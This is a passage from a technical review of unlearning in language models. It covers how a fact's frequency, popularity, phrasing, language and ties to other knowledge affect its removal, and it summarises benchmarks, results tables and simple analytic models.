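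"Low" is relative to other facts of the same kind. Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, is in the low group although it occurs near the name of its country 44,341 times, twice the median for books in the high group. The experiment shows that frequency matters among facts of one kind, but it doesn't establish a threshold above which a fact becomes sticky.

### Mixed results on popular subjects

*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions about real entities. The researchers measured each fact's popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject, and compared removing the most popular facts with removing the least popular. Before removing any facts, they fine-tuned each model on all of them so that it knew the rare ones too. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B when the forget set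 was 10% of the facts. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Rare targets | Retained facts | Popular targets | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

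Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss added. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal representations of the target text towards a random vector while holding those of retained text in place.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude from these results that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. Only part of the table supports this. RMU did remove less of the popular facts for about the same damage, and gradient difference left them untouched. But gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Retained knowledge also suffered more in these runs, but more had been removed. With NPO, the retained score fell by about 0.27 points for each point lost on the targets for popular facts and 0.26 for rare ones, which is practically the same. With gradient ascent, this ratio was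 twice as high for popular facts. However, damage tends to accelerate as removal nears completion, and only the popular facts came close to complete removal, so the two ratios aren't comparable.

Another run suggests the opposite of the paper's conclusion. With a forget set of 15% and the lowest learning rate tested, gradient ascent halved the score on popular facts and left the retained score at 0.84. The same settings lowered the score on rare facts only from 0.97 to 0.94.

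On Gemma 7B, popular facts looked much harder to remove than rare ones. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.89, while the score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to between 0.25 and 0.32. However, the score on retained facts hardly changed when these methods targeted popular facts, so we don't know how much a stronger run would have lowered it.

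A deeper problem with the design is that most of the rare facts were new to the model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.05 on the rarest 15%. Comparing popular facts with rare ones therefore also compares facts learned in pretraining with facts just added by fine-tuning. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, built a second benchmark that accounts for both a fact's popularity and its origin.

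### Facts with popular answers are more often damaged by accident

The studies described so far try to remove the facts they measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, instead change one fact and look at what happens to others. They built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts that they checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They call a fact popular if many other facts in the network point to the same answer.

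Each experiment trained a model on a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. The training data stated the claim in 150 questions and answers and included 500 unrelated ones to keep the model stable. After training, the model answered questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away from the claim. Across four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, 36% of those answers had become wrong, ranging from 21% in Gemma 4 31B to 52% in Qwen3.5 9B.

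All four models more often started getting a fact wrong when its answer was popular, whether the altered fact was popular or rare. Confusion between similar names explains little of the damage. When the altered entity and the affected one had nearly identical names, 64% of answers became wrong, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues also report that altering a popular fact does wider damage than altering a rare one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern is clear only in Qwen3.5 9B, and a separate experiment on that model contradicts it. In that experiment, changing ten rare facts made 85.1% of the tested answers wrong, compared with 80.5% for ten popular ones.

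It's also doubtful that the errors spread along the links of the network. In the experiments on Qwen3.5 9B, the share of wrong answers fell only from 94% among immediate neighbours to 75% five links away. When the researchers made 100 changes at once, drawn from a public benchmark, the model got 90% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, even though those questions shared no entity with the changes. This looks like general damage, so the study is probably best taken as evidence about which facts a badly damaged model gets wrong first.

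Protecting popular facts reduced errors on other facts. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output on 100 questions unrelated to the altered facts. The share of wrong answers in Qwen3.5 9B fell from 79.8% to 68.0% when those questions had popular answers, to 71.6% when they had rare answers, and to 74.7% when they were chosen at random.

### Why the results need not conflict

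Krishnan and colleagues found frequent facts hard to remove, while Zhang and colleagues found popular facts easy to damage, but the two groups measured different things. Krishnan and colleagues trained against the facts they tested. Zhang and colleagues replaced some facts and measured whether the model forgot others. They also say that popular facts are easier to change directly, but they counted errors only in facts they had not targeted.

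"Frequent" and "popular" don't mean the same thing either:

| Study | Measure |
|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Passages in the training text where subject and answer occur close together (biographies: number of repeats) |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Training passages that mention both subject and answer, under any name |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | Wikipedia page views of the subject |
| Zhang and colleagues | Facts in the network that point to the answer |

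One of the low-frequency facts for OLMo-7B was that the Tian Tan Buddha, a large statue in Hong Kong, is made of bronze. The statue's name and "bronze" occur together 239 times in Dolma. But bronze is the right answer to many questions, so the same fact would probably count as popular in a network like FACTPROP. Across 35,868 entities, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the number of facts pointing to an entity and the frequency of its name in Wikipedia text, on logarithmic scales. This means that one quantity accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. The correlation for page views was lower, at 0.34. The sports broadcaster ESPN, for example, was the answer to at least 15 facts in the network but appeared only once in the sampled text.

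A rare, poorly learned fact can therefore have a very popular answer. Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right, but it may have gotten some right without having learned them. A model that hasn't learned where a small company is based will often answer "the United States" and be correct. Such an answer would have a small margin over the alternatives and would be easily lost. The study doesn't report margins, so we can't tell how many of the damaged facts were of this kind.

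### Testing the margin-and-overlap formula

According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, an old fact is safer from new training when its margin is large, and less safe when its subject's key overlaps with the keys of many new subjects. If appearing more often in pretraining raises a fact's margin, the formula should help explain at least the results on deliberate removal.

We can work out how much repetition should help by reducing their simplified memory to one fact with two possible answers. Let m be the margin of the right answer, whose probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). One training step on the fact raises the right answer's score by η(1 − p) and lowers the wrong one's by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. The margin therefore grows by

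2η(1 − p) = 2η / (1 + e^m)

per step, and the growth slows as the model becomes more confident. Treating the steps as continuous and starting from m = 0, the margin after n exposures satisfies

m + e^m = 1 + 2ηn

For large n, this gives m ≈ ln(2ηn). With η = 0.1, the margin is about 2.9 after 100 exposures and 5.3 after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so repetition protects a fact from accidental damage but with sharply diminishing returns.

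Deliberate removal by gradient ascent, by contrast, reverses the training steps, so at the same learning rate it needs about as many steps to bring the margin back to zero as there were exposures. A fact seen 1,000 times takes ten times as long to remove as one seen 100 times, although its margin is less than twice as large. Removal is slowest at the beginning, when p is close to 1 and each step hardly changes the weights.

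This fits the results on OLMo-7B, where frequent facts resisted longer. It also fits the biographies if the extra exposures mainly strengthened the path from biography text to answer, because the models had never trained on questions about either group. It doesn't fit the UNLamb results on Llama 3.1 8B, where gradient ascent removed popular facts faster. This may be because popular subjects overlap more with each other, so each removal step also weakens the other targets and facts that should be kept. Borisiuk and colleagues didn't measure this overlap.

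More direct evidence suggests that firmly held facts are less likely to be damaged by accident. In their two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues again found that MaybeKnown facts suffered heavier losses than HighlyKnown ones, by about 7 points. Gottesman and colleagues found something similar without changing any weights. They gave a model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and recorded whether it continued with the false answer. It did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Facts that the model had alternately gotten right and wrong during pretraining were also easier to override.

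The overlap part of the formula doesn't explain the FACTPROP result. It concerns similarity between subjects, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted links to the answer, and two facts can share an answer without having similar subjects.

However, the systematic push, which the final formula drops, does depend on the answers. Take an old subject and a possible answer y that is not the answer to any of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues show that training on M new facts changes the score of y for the old subject, on average, by

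−η × (p₁ρ₁ + p₂ρ₂ + … + p_Mρ_M)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to y for the first new subject before training, and ρ₁ is the overlap between that subject's key and the old subject's key. Each time the model wrongly predicts y for a new subject, training lowers the probability of y for every old subject whose key overlaps with the new one's.

Kaplan and colleagues treat this push as bounded because they assume that the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on have a limited sum for any one answer. That assumption is less safe for popular answers, since a model tends to guess them when it doesn't know. Suppose we teach a model 100 invented places, none of them in the United States or Bhutan, and it starts by giving "United States" a probability of 0.3 for each place and "Bhutan" a probability of 0.001. With η = 0.1 and an overlap of 0.5 throughout, one pass lowers the score of "United States"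 by 1.5 for every old place and that of "Bhutan" by 0.005. The model is then at much greater risk of forgetting that a real place is in the United States than that one is in Bhutan.

Palit and colleagues reach a similar result through a different analysis. They find that one part of the push that all old facts share is proportional to the difference between the model's average prediction for the new facts and those facts' actual answers. If the model predicts an answer too often for the new facts, this part of the push therefore makes that answer less likely for every old fact too.

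This could reconcile the two findings. Frequent exposure gives a fact a larger margin, which makes it harder to remove on purpose, while a popular answer is pushed down whenever training corrects the model's guesses. Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are two reasons for caution. In most of the FACTPROP experiments, the false training data concerned a single fact the model already knew, so the strongest downward push would fall on facts with the same original answer, not on popular answers in general. Zhang and colleagues also changed only some of the attention weights, which alters the keys that the derivation holds fixed. A proper test would compare old facts that have the same relation and margin but whose answers differ in popularity.

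Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare facts may fade because keeping them does little to reduce the training loss, and that popular facts may change because they interfere with the new fact. A result from Kaplan and colleagues fits the first half of this explanation, since it shows that weak knowledge can disappear without any new fact to interfere with it. Training a model only on HighlyKnown facts cut its accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16% to 5%, while training on a mixture that included new facts left it at about 14%.

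### What else varies with frequency

In ordinary text, things that are mentioned often also have more connections to other things. The frequent capitals for OLMo-7B include Beijing and Paris, which appear in thousands of contexts besides questions about capitals. The infrequent ones include the capitals of Kiribati and the Marshall Islands. A difference between the two groups may therefore come from these connections as much as from frequency. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this problem in their invented biographies by drawing every person's attributes at random, so the people who appeared more often had no more connections than the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of an entity's connections from that of the frequency of the fact or of its relation.

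Counting how often two names appear near each other is also a rough measure of how often a text states a fact about them. "Jesus" and "Mary" occur close together about nine million times in Dolma, and many of those passages won't say that she was his mother. How a text refers to entities may matter too. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, Gottesman and colleagues found that their model did better on those whose passages more often named both entities rather than using a pronoun or nickname.

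Timing is harder to separate from frequency, because a common fact will almost certainly appear again near the end of training, while a rare one may have appeared once near the beginning. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and compared what it had learned and forgotten with the facts that appeared in each interval. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, but the peak varied by relation. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion.

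In the same experiment, the model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. The additional forgetting may only reflect how many frequent facts the model already knew, rather than show that common knowledge is fragile. The percentages appear to be shares of all the facts in each group, not of those the model already knew, so a group with more known facts can also lose more. The biography experiment is less open to objections about timing, because the models went through the whole collection 100 times in random order.

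But that experiment has a different weakness, because Krishnan and colleagues also reworded each biography when they repeated it. They had 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and drew new ones for each copy, so a frequent person's employer appeared in up to ten wordings and an infrequent person's in only one. They drew from the same 50 patterns again for the test. The chance that the test wording of a person's employer had already appeared in training was therefore 2% for an infrequent person and about 18% for a frequent one. The 20 points of surviving accuracy could come from repetition, varied wording, or both.

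## How many ways a fact was phrased

Intuitively, a fact should be harder to remove if the model learned it in varied wording. This assumes that each phrasing in the training data creates a separate association between a pattern of words and the answer, and that removal breaks only the associations it trains on. If both assumptions hold, a fact learned in ten phrasings should be more likely to survive than a fact learned in one when we test it in words that the removal didn't use.

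The second premise has some support. For example, Ye and colleagues found that teaching a model to refuse plain questions hardly changed its answers to multiple-choice questions. The first premise is more doubtful.

### One route or many

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had one sentence for each of six attributes, a format that Krishnan and colleagues later copied. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. To answer these, a model has to draw on the biographies.

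| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The model trained on only one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly, yet it couldn't answer most questions about them. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, and got 33% of those right. A model more than five times larger did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

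To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier read all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

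Training on varied phrasings therefore lets a model answer questions about a fact in new forms, apparently because the model comes to associate the fact with the name instead of with a particular text. It can then use this one association to answer many phrasings, rather than a separate route for each. If so, a developer who weakens that association should weaken the answer in all of those phrasings at once.

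A classifier can show that information is present at some point in the network, but not that the model uses it there. The explanation is still plausible, because the model generally answered more questions when the classifier could read the attributes earlier in the biography. The shared route also has limits. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that the model almost always failed inverse questions, which give an attribute and ask for the person, even when it had stored the facts perfectly.

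When only some people had biographies phrased in varied ways, the model also got better at answering questions about the others. A fact that appears in only one wording may therefore still become tied to the name if the rest of the training data is varied, as web text is.

### Removing facts learned in one wording or three

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether varied phrasing makes facts harder to remove. They added paraphrases written by GPT-4o to two sets of invented facts. Eval-DU+ states their 862 family and biographical facts in sentences such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". TOFU+ is based on Maini and colleagues' questions about invented authors.

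They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on a single description of every fact and one on three. They then removed 100 randomly chosen facts from Eval-DU+, or all 40 facts about two authors from TOFU+, using gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, both without a retain loss. They ran each method on the exact training texts, one new wording per fact, or three new wordings per fact. They scored each fact by the probability of the statement's final key word in Eval-DU+ and of the reference answer in TOFU+.

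With four combinations of model and dataset, this gave 24 pairs of runs. Wu and colleagues compared each pair on Norm-AUC and on the unnormalised area, making 48 comparisons. The version with three descriptions did as well or better in 44 of them when tested in wordings the model had not been trained on, by the paper's count, though its rounded scores give 43. It did as well or better in 39 when tested in the exact training wording. The table shows the scores in new wordings, with Norm-AUC averaged over the six combinations of removal method and removal text.

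| Model and data | Score before removal, one wording | Score before removal, three wordings | Norm-AUC, one wording | Norm-AUC, three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eval-DU+ | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The result is the opposite of what the intuitive argument predicts, but the advantage of three wordings is small, about 0.03 on average. It is also less consistent than the count of 44 suggests. The unnormalised area favours three wordings in all 24 pairs, but it gives higher scores to models that knew more before removal, and the models with three wordings knew more. On Norm-AUC, three wordings did better in 18 pairs, equally well in one and worse in five. Three of those five involve Llama-3-8B, for which the comparison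 is a draw.

In tests that used the exact training wording, the largest exceptions came from gradient ascent on the training texts themselves. On TOFU+, this gave a Norm-AUC of 0.90 for facts learned in one wording and 0.78 for facts learned in three. A developer who has the only text that taught the model a fact can therefore remove that text very selectively. But the same runs scored only 0.65 and 0.62 on new wordings, so much of the selectivity applied to the text rather than the fact.

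The models learned all of these facts through fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained on Eval-DU+ with the pretraining objective, which brings the experiment a little closer to how models learn most of what they know, but they leave testing pretrained knowledge to future work.

### Why repeated biographies were harder to remove

Krishnan and colleagues found that biographies repeated in new wordings were harder to remove, which seems to conflict with the result from Wu and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Wu and colleagues gave every fact three wordings, so the facts to be kept became stronger along with the facts to be removed. Krishnan and colleagues repeated the biographies of only one group, which made the facts about that group stronger than the rest.

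The tests differed too. Krishnan and colleagues saw the difference only when the model had to complete a biography, a format they had not used for removal. Wu and colleagues changed the wording between removal and test but kept the same format.

Both studies also changed repetition and wording together. In the Llama-2-7B runs, for example, Wu and colleagues trained for five epochs whether a fact had one description or three, so facts with three descriptions appeared in training three times as often.

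The associative memory suggests how repetition and varied wording could have opposite effects. Suppose the key for a sentence about Milan has two perpendicular parts, one from the name, with squared length a², and one from the wording, with squared length b² = 1 − a². Let different wordings have perpendicular parts as well. The model sees the fact N times, spread evenly over W wordings, and for simplicity each exposure adds the same amount to the memory. The score of "Italy" is then proportional to

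N × (a² + b²/W) in a wording from training

N × a² in a new wording

Now apply gradient ascent to a sentence in a new wording. Each step lowers the score by a² in every other wording, so bringing the score in the training wordings down to zero takes

N × (1 + b²/(a²W)) steps

With a² = 0.5, removal takes 2N steps for a fact learned in one wording, about 1.3N for three wordings and close to N for many. A fact is therefore easier to remove if it was learned in more wordings, and harder if it was repeated more often. If the wanted facts are repeated just as often, their scores grow in the same proportion and the trade-off stays the same. If only the target facts are repeated more, the extra removal steps act on wanted facts that are no stronger than before.

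The calculation leaves out the fact that learning slows as a model becomes confident. It also treats a² as fixed, although Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that varied wording increases the share of the key that comes from the name. This increase could explain why Wu and colleagues saw an advantage even in new wordings, where W drops out of the formula. When more of the key comes from the name, less of each removal step falls on patterns of wording that other facts also use.

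An experiment could separate the two effects by training four models on invented biographies, with the target group treated differently in each:

| Copies of each biography per epoch | One wording | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same text in every epoch | A different wording each epoch, in rotation |
| Ten | Ten identical copies | Ten copies, each worded differently |

All four models would learn the same biographies, each in a single wording, of the people they should remember. The models must be separate because varying the biographies of some people affects what a model can answer about others. The experimenters would remove the target facts until each model had lost the same amount of the knowledge it should keep, then test for the target facts in new wordings, both as questions and as biographies. If only repetition protects facts, more will survive in the bottom row than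 in the top row, and the columns will not differ. If the intuitive argument is right, more will survive in the right-hand column than in the left, whereas the shared-route explanation implies that the same number or fewer will. Repeating the experiment with the biographies to be kept repeated and worded like the targets would show how much the results depend on the baseline. The experiment could be inexpensive, because models as small as Krishnan and colleagues' would be enough.

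### The wording used in removal

Developers seldom know which sentences taught a model a fact, so they usually have to write new ones to remove it. Wu and colleagues' scores suggest that several wordings work better than one. Removal with three wordings gave a higher Norm-AUC than removal with one in 13 of 16 cases, measured on wordings used in neither training nor removal. The average gain was 0.05 with task-vector subtraction and 0.01 with gradient ascent. For facts learned in one wording, a single new sentence worked better than the exact training text in six of eight cases.

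Results on hazardous knowledge from pretraining suggest that the wording of the text used to remove it matters little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, used RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons where guessing gives 25%, fell from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original documents and to 31.4% with versions rewritten by a language model. General knowledge was practically the same in both cases, and the questions that the two models got wrong overlapped by more than 93%. Rewording did more harm when they used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from another model. Both versions of the text removed nearly all the target knowledge, but the rewritten one lowered the score on knowledge the model was meant to keep to 50.7, compared with 57.2 for the original.

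Wang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the technical terms that survive rewriting. Removal using only the terms a language model had picked out as important worked about as well as removal using the full text. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a random 5% of the biosecurity documents was enough if training continued for longer, and they offer a similar explanation. With 1% of the documents, RMU needed more than 70 epochs instead of the usual one. Models unlearned on such small subsets may also relearn the material more easily.

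This is weak evidence that RMU removes individual facts however they are worded. After removal, Wang and colleagues' models continued a passage about vaccine delivery with strings of symbols and line breaks. A model that breaks down whenever a prompt contains biosecurity terms will do badly on any question that uses them, however the question is phrased. A better test would be to ask for the same facts in everyday language.

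### Other paraphrases, scripts and languages

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested carry-over much more widely, with 25 types of English paraphrase and 174 combinations of language and script. Here too, the models learned the facts in fine-tuning.

After removal with SimNPO, English questions with a changed modal verb gave the right answer a higher probability than another paraphrase of the same question did in 68% of comparisons, the highest rate for any type of paraphrase. The rate was 78% before removal, so these questions were already good at drawing out the answer and weren't especially resistant to removal. By contrast, the rate for questions that moved information into subordinate clauses rose from 55% to 59%.

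A change of script made far more difference. In one example, Skow and colleagues trained against Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001 for the question in that alphabet, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in the usual Hindi script. Across 318 facts, the log-probability of the answer fell by 6.05 more with SimNPO and 8.26 more with RMU when removal and test used the same script than when they used different ones. Even the person's name consists of different tokens in the two scripts, so they may not share a route that starts from the name.

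To test whether removal carries over between languages, the researchers taught models facts in one of 27 languages and removed them in the same language. They stopped once the probability of the right answer had fallen at least 95% of the way to its level in a reference model trained without the facts. The table shows how far the probability had fallen, on the same scale, when they changed the language of the question or of both the question and the answer.

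| Method | Original language | Question translated | Question and answer translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Values above 100% mean that the answer became less likely than in the reference model. The averages also hide large differences between languages. In the language where removal worked worst, RMU left 75% of the access and SimNPO left 49%.

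Removal carries over well to translated questions, which is hard to reconcile with the Hindi result. One difference is that the Hindi runs stopped after 100 updates, not after a set amount of forgetting. Both removal and learning carry over less reliably to answers in another language. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was translated, and by 0.09 when the question and answer both were. The percentages in the last column therefore describe the removal of little knowledge.

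The results are very different when a model learns the same facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught nine models facts in six languages each, then used SimNPO to remove them in only one. On average, the models kept about 82% of their access to the facts in the other five languages, compared with 18% when they had learned the facts in a single language. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models taught in one language knew much less in the others to begin with, and those taught in six also saw each fact more often. Still, it is the best evidence for the intuitive argument, which seems to work better for languages than for paraphrases. Teaching a fact directly in a second language appears to create another way to access it, which removal in the first language leaves mostly intact.

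Training against the facts in all six languages prevents more complete answers than training in English alone, but it also produces more gibberish. After removal in English alone, the models gave the complete answer in 55% of their responses across the six languages, and 3% of responses were gibberish. Removal in all six languages cut complete answers to 14% but raised gibberish to 17%. Removal in the best sets of three languages had similar results, with 20% complete answers and 13% gibberish.

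## How closely a fact is tied to other knowledge

Real facts, unlike those in Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies, differ in how closely they are connected to other knowledge. Papers on unlearning often use "entanglement" for three different kinds of connection: shared text, shared representation and logical inference. Two facts can have any one of these without the others.

Facts share text when a model learned them from the same passage. They can share text even if their subjects are different and neither implies the other, as when a village newsletter reports in one sentence that Teodora Vass plays the oboe and that the church has a new roof.

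Facts share a representation when the model's internal states for their subjects are similar. In the associative memory, this similarity is the overlap between keys. Bergadena, a place invented by Kaplan and colleagues, has a representation close to those of real cities such as Milan, even though no text mentions Bergadena and Milan together and nobody could infer one's country from the other's.

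A fact is logically tied to other facts that imply it. Suppose one page states that Vass was born in the year Halley's Comet last passed the Sun, and an astronomy site gives that year as 1986. Anyone who knows both facts can work out when she was born. This inference works even if the comet's date and her birth year never appear on the same page, and even though a comet and an oboist presumably have quite different representations.

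Different kinds of ties often occur together. A father and son, for example, tend to appear in the same articles and have similar names, and each one's relationship to the other implies the reverse. An experiment that varies one kind of tie can therefore easily vary another.

### Facts in the same passage

In the experiments on wording, Wu and colleagues taught models each fact in its own sentences. In other runs, they used narrative passages that each covered everything about one invented person. A passage about Richard Perry, for example, gave his birth year, job, wife and children within two sentences. They then removed 100 of the 862 facts, chosen at random, so a typical passage contained one fact to remove and seven or eight to keep.

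They also tried two changes. In the first, they removed all 102 facts about 12 people, so that no passage mixed facts to remove with facts to keep. In the second, they kept the random targets but built each passage by joining separate sentences, one per fact. The table shows Norm-AUC in new wordings, averaged over three models, two removal methods, and removal with either one or three newly written sentences per fact.

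| Training text | Facts removed | Average Norm-AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative passages | 100 at random | 0.50 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Narrative passages | All facts about 12 people | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Passages of separate sentences | 100 at random | 0.61 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Separate sentences, each on its own | 100 at random | 0.64 | 0.59–0.72 |

With narratives and random targets, the average of 0.50 means removal was no better than indiscriminate damage. Weaker learning doesn't explain this, because models taught one sentence per fact knew the facts about equally well beforehand and averaged 0.63 in the same test.

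The gain from following passage boundaries is hard to attribute to shared text alone. When the developer removes everything about a person, the facts to keep are all about other people, so they share neither text nor a subject with the targets. Part of the improvement may come from the two sets of facts having less similar representations.

Comparing narratives with separate sentences gives cleaner evidence, because the people, the targets and the grouping into passages stay the same. Joining separate sentences into a passage did very little damage compared with training on them singly, which suggests that the damage comes from connecting facts in one narrative. However, the researchers removed and tested facts in single sentences, a format that the models trained on narratives had not seen. When they trained against the original narratives instead, the average for random targets was 0.55,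 although those passages also contained facts to keep. The mismatch in format may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers rewrite training text so that facts they are likely to be asked to remove have their own sentences. They acknowledge that developers often can't tell in advance which facts these will be.

### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

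A request to remove a whole series of novels matches the boundaries of the text about as closely as any request can. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They rejected plain gradient ascent because most words in a novel are ordinary English, and this shared text ties the books to the language itself. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", gradient ascent on it also makes the model worse at predicting what follows "my name is".

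They tried instead to estimate what a model that had never processed the books would have predicted. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The original model then made predictions from the translated text. The researchers also trained a copy of the model further on the books, and used it to find tokens that the translation had failed to make generic. For each possible next token, they computed

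generic score = score on translated text − α × max(0, copy's score − score on translated text)

with α = 5. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to continue the original text with the tokens that had the highest generic scores.

After 120 steps of fine-tuning, the model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 points. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. The researchers did find a few leaks. When they asked for famous fictional schools, the model still named Hogwarts, but said it came from a "Harry Hex" series by another writer.

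Later tests found much more remaining knowledge. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed the large drop in familiarity but found that the altered model answered short trivia questions about the books slightly better than the original. They argue that the familiarity score favours this method, because a high score requires the distinctive terms that the training teaches the model to avoid. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, the model correctly explains what a muggle is but names Terry Pratchett as the author of the Harry Potter books. Like the misplaced Hogwarts, this suggests that training broke some links between the facts and left others intact.

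Evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which questions in Russian readily drew out facts about the characters. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian and still found less familiarity than in the original model, but the original also did poorly in those languages.

The attempt also removed knowledge outside the target. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the model might lose knowledge from other writing about the books, such as the Wikipedia article. Lynch and colleagues found losses in English mythology and in knowledge of how the films were made. These losses occurred, and some of the targeted knowledge remained, even though the developers had the complete books and had added a million tokens of invented discussions and reference articles. The series is also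 extremely popular, so we can't tell how much of the remaining knowledge persisted because of its connections to other knowledge and how much because of repetition.

### Similar internal representations

The clearest early test of shared representation used image classifiers, which are networks that assign pictures to categories. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured how thoroughly the images to remove were mixed with those to keep in the network's last internal layer:

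entanglement score = (V_R + V_S) / [½ (D_R² + D_S²)]

V_R is the average squared distance of the retained images from their own mean, and V_S is the same quantity for the images to remove. D_R and D_S are the distances of these two means from the mean of all images. The score is therefore high when each group is widely spread and the two means are close together. If two groups of equal size each have variance 1 along a single dimension, the score is 0.5 when their means are 4 apart and 200 when they are 0.2 apart.

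The researchers chose sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the scores averaged 310, 1,077 and 1,612, so even the "low" set was thoroughly mixed with the rest. Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one. Methods that train the network to mislabel the target images did worst. Zhao and colleagues think the wrong label spreads to retained images with similar representations, much as a new fact in the associative memory disturbs its neighbours.

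Their measure of success multiplies three terms, one each for the target images, the retained images and new test images. Each term is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned network and a retrained one. A network that still recognises 10% too many targets scores 0.9 if it is otherwise perfect, and so does one that has lost 10% of the retained images. The result shows that mixed representations make good unlearning rarer, but we can't tell from the combined score whether the targets resisted removal or accuracy on the other images fell.

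*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses this tie in an unlearning method for language models. The method trains harder against examples whose representations are close to those of retained examples, and limits how far each answer's likelihood may fall by estimating what a retrained model would do. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, adding the method to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 while preserving utility. That gain reflects both parts of the method, so it doesn't show that closely tied facts need stronger training to remove. Examples with representations close to retained ones also tended to be more strongly memorised, which could be another reason they would need it.

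Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked which facts leak after unlearning. They explain their results by shared representation, but they measured how often the people and things in a prompt appear together in the source text. Before unlearning, models answered prompts about well-connected names more accurately. This advantage shrank but remained after unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method. After gradient ascent it reversed, and the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive.

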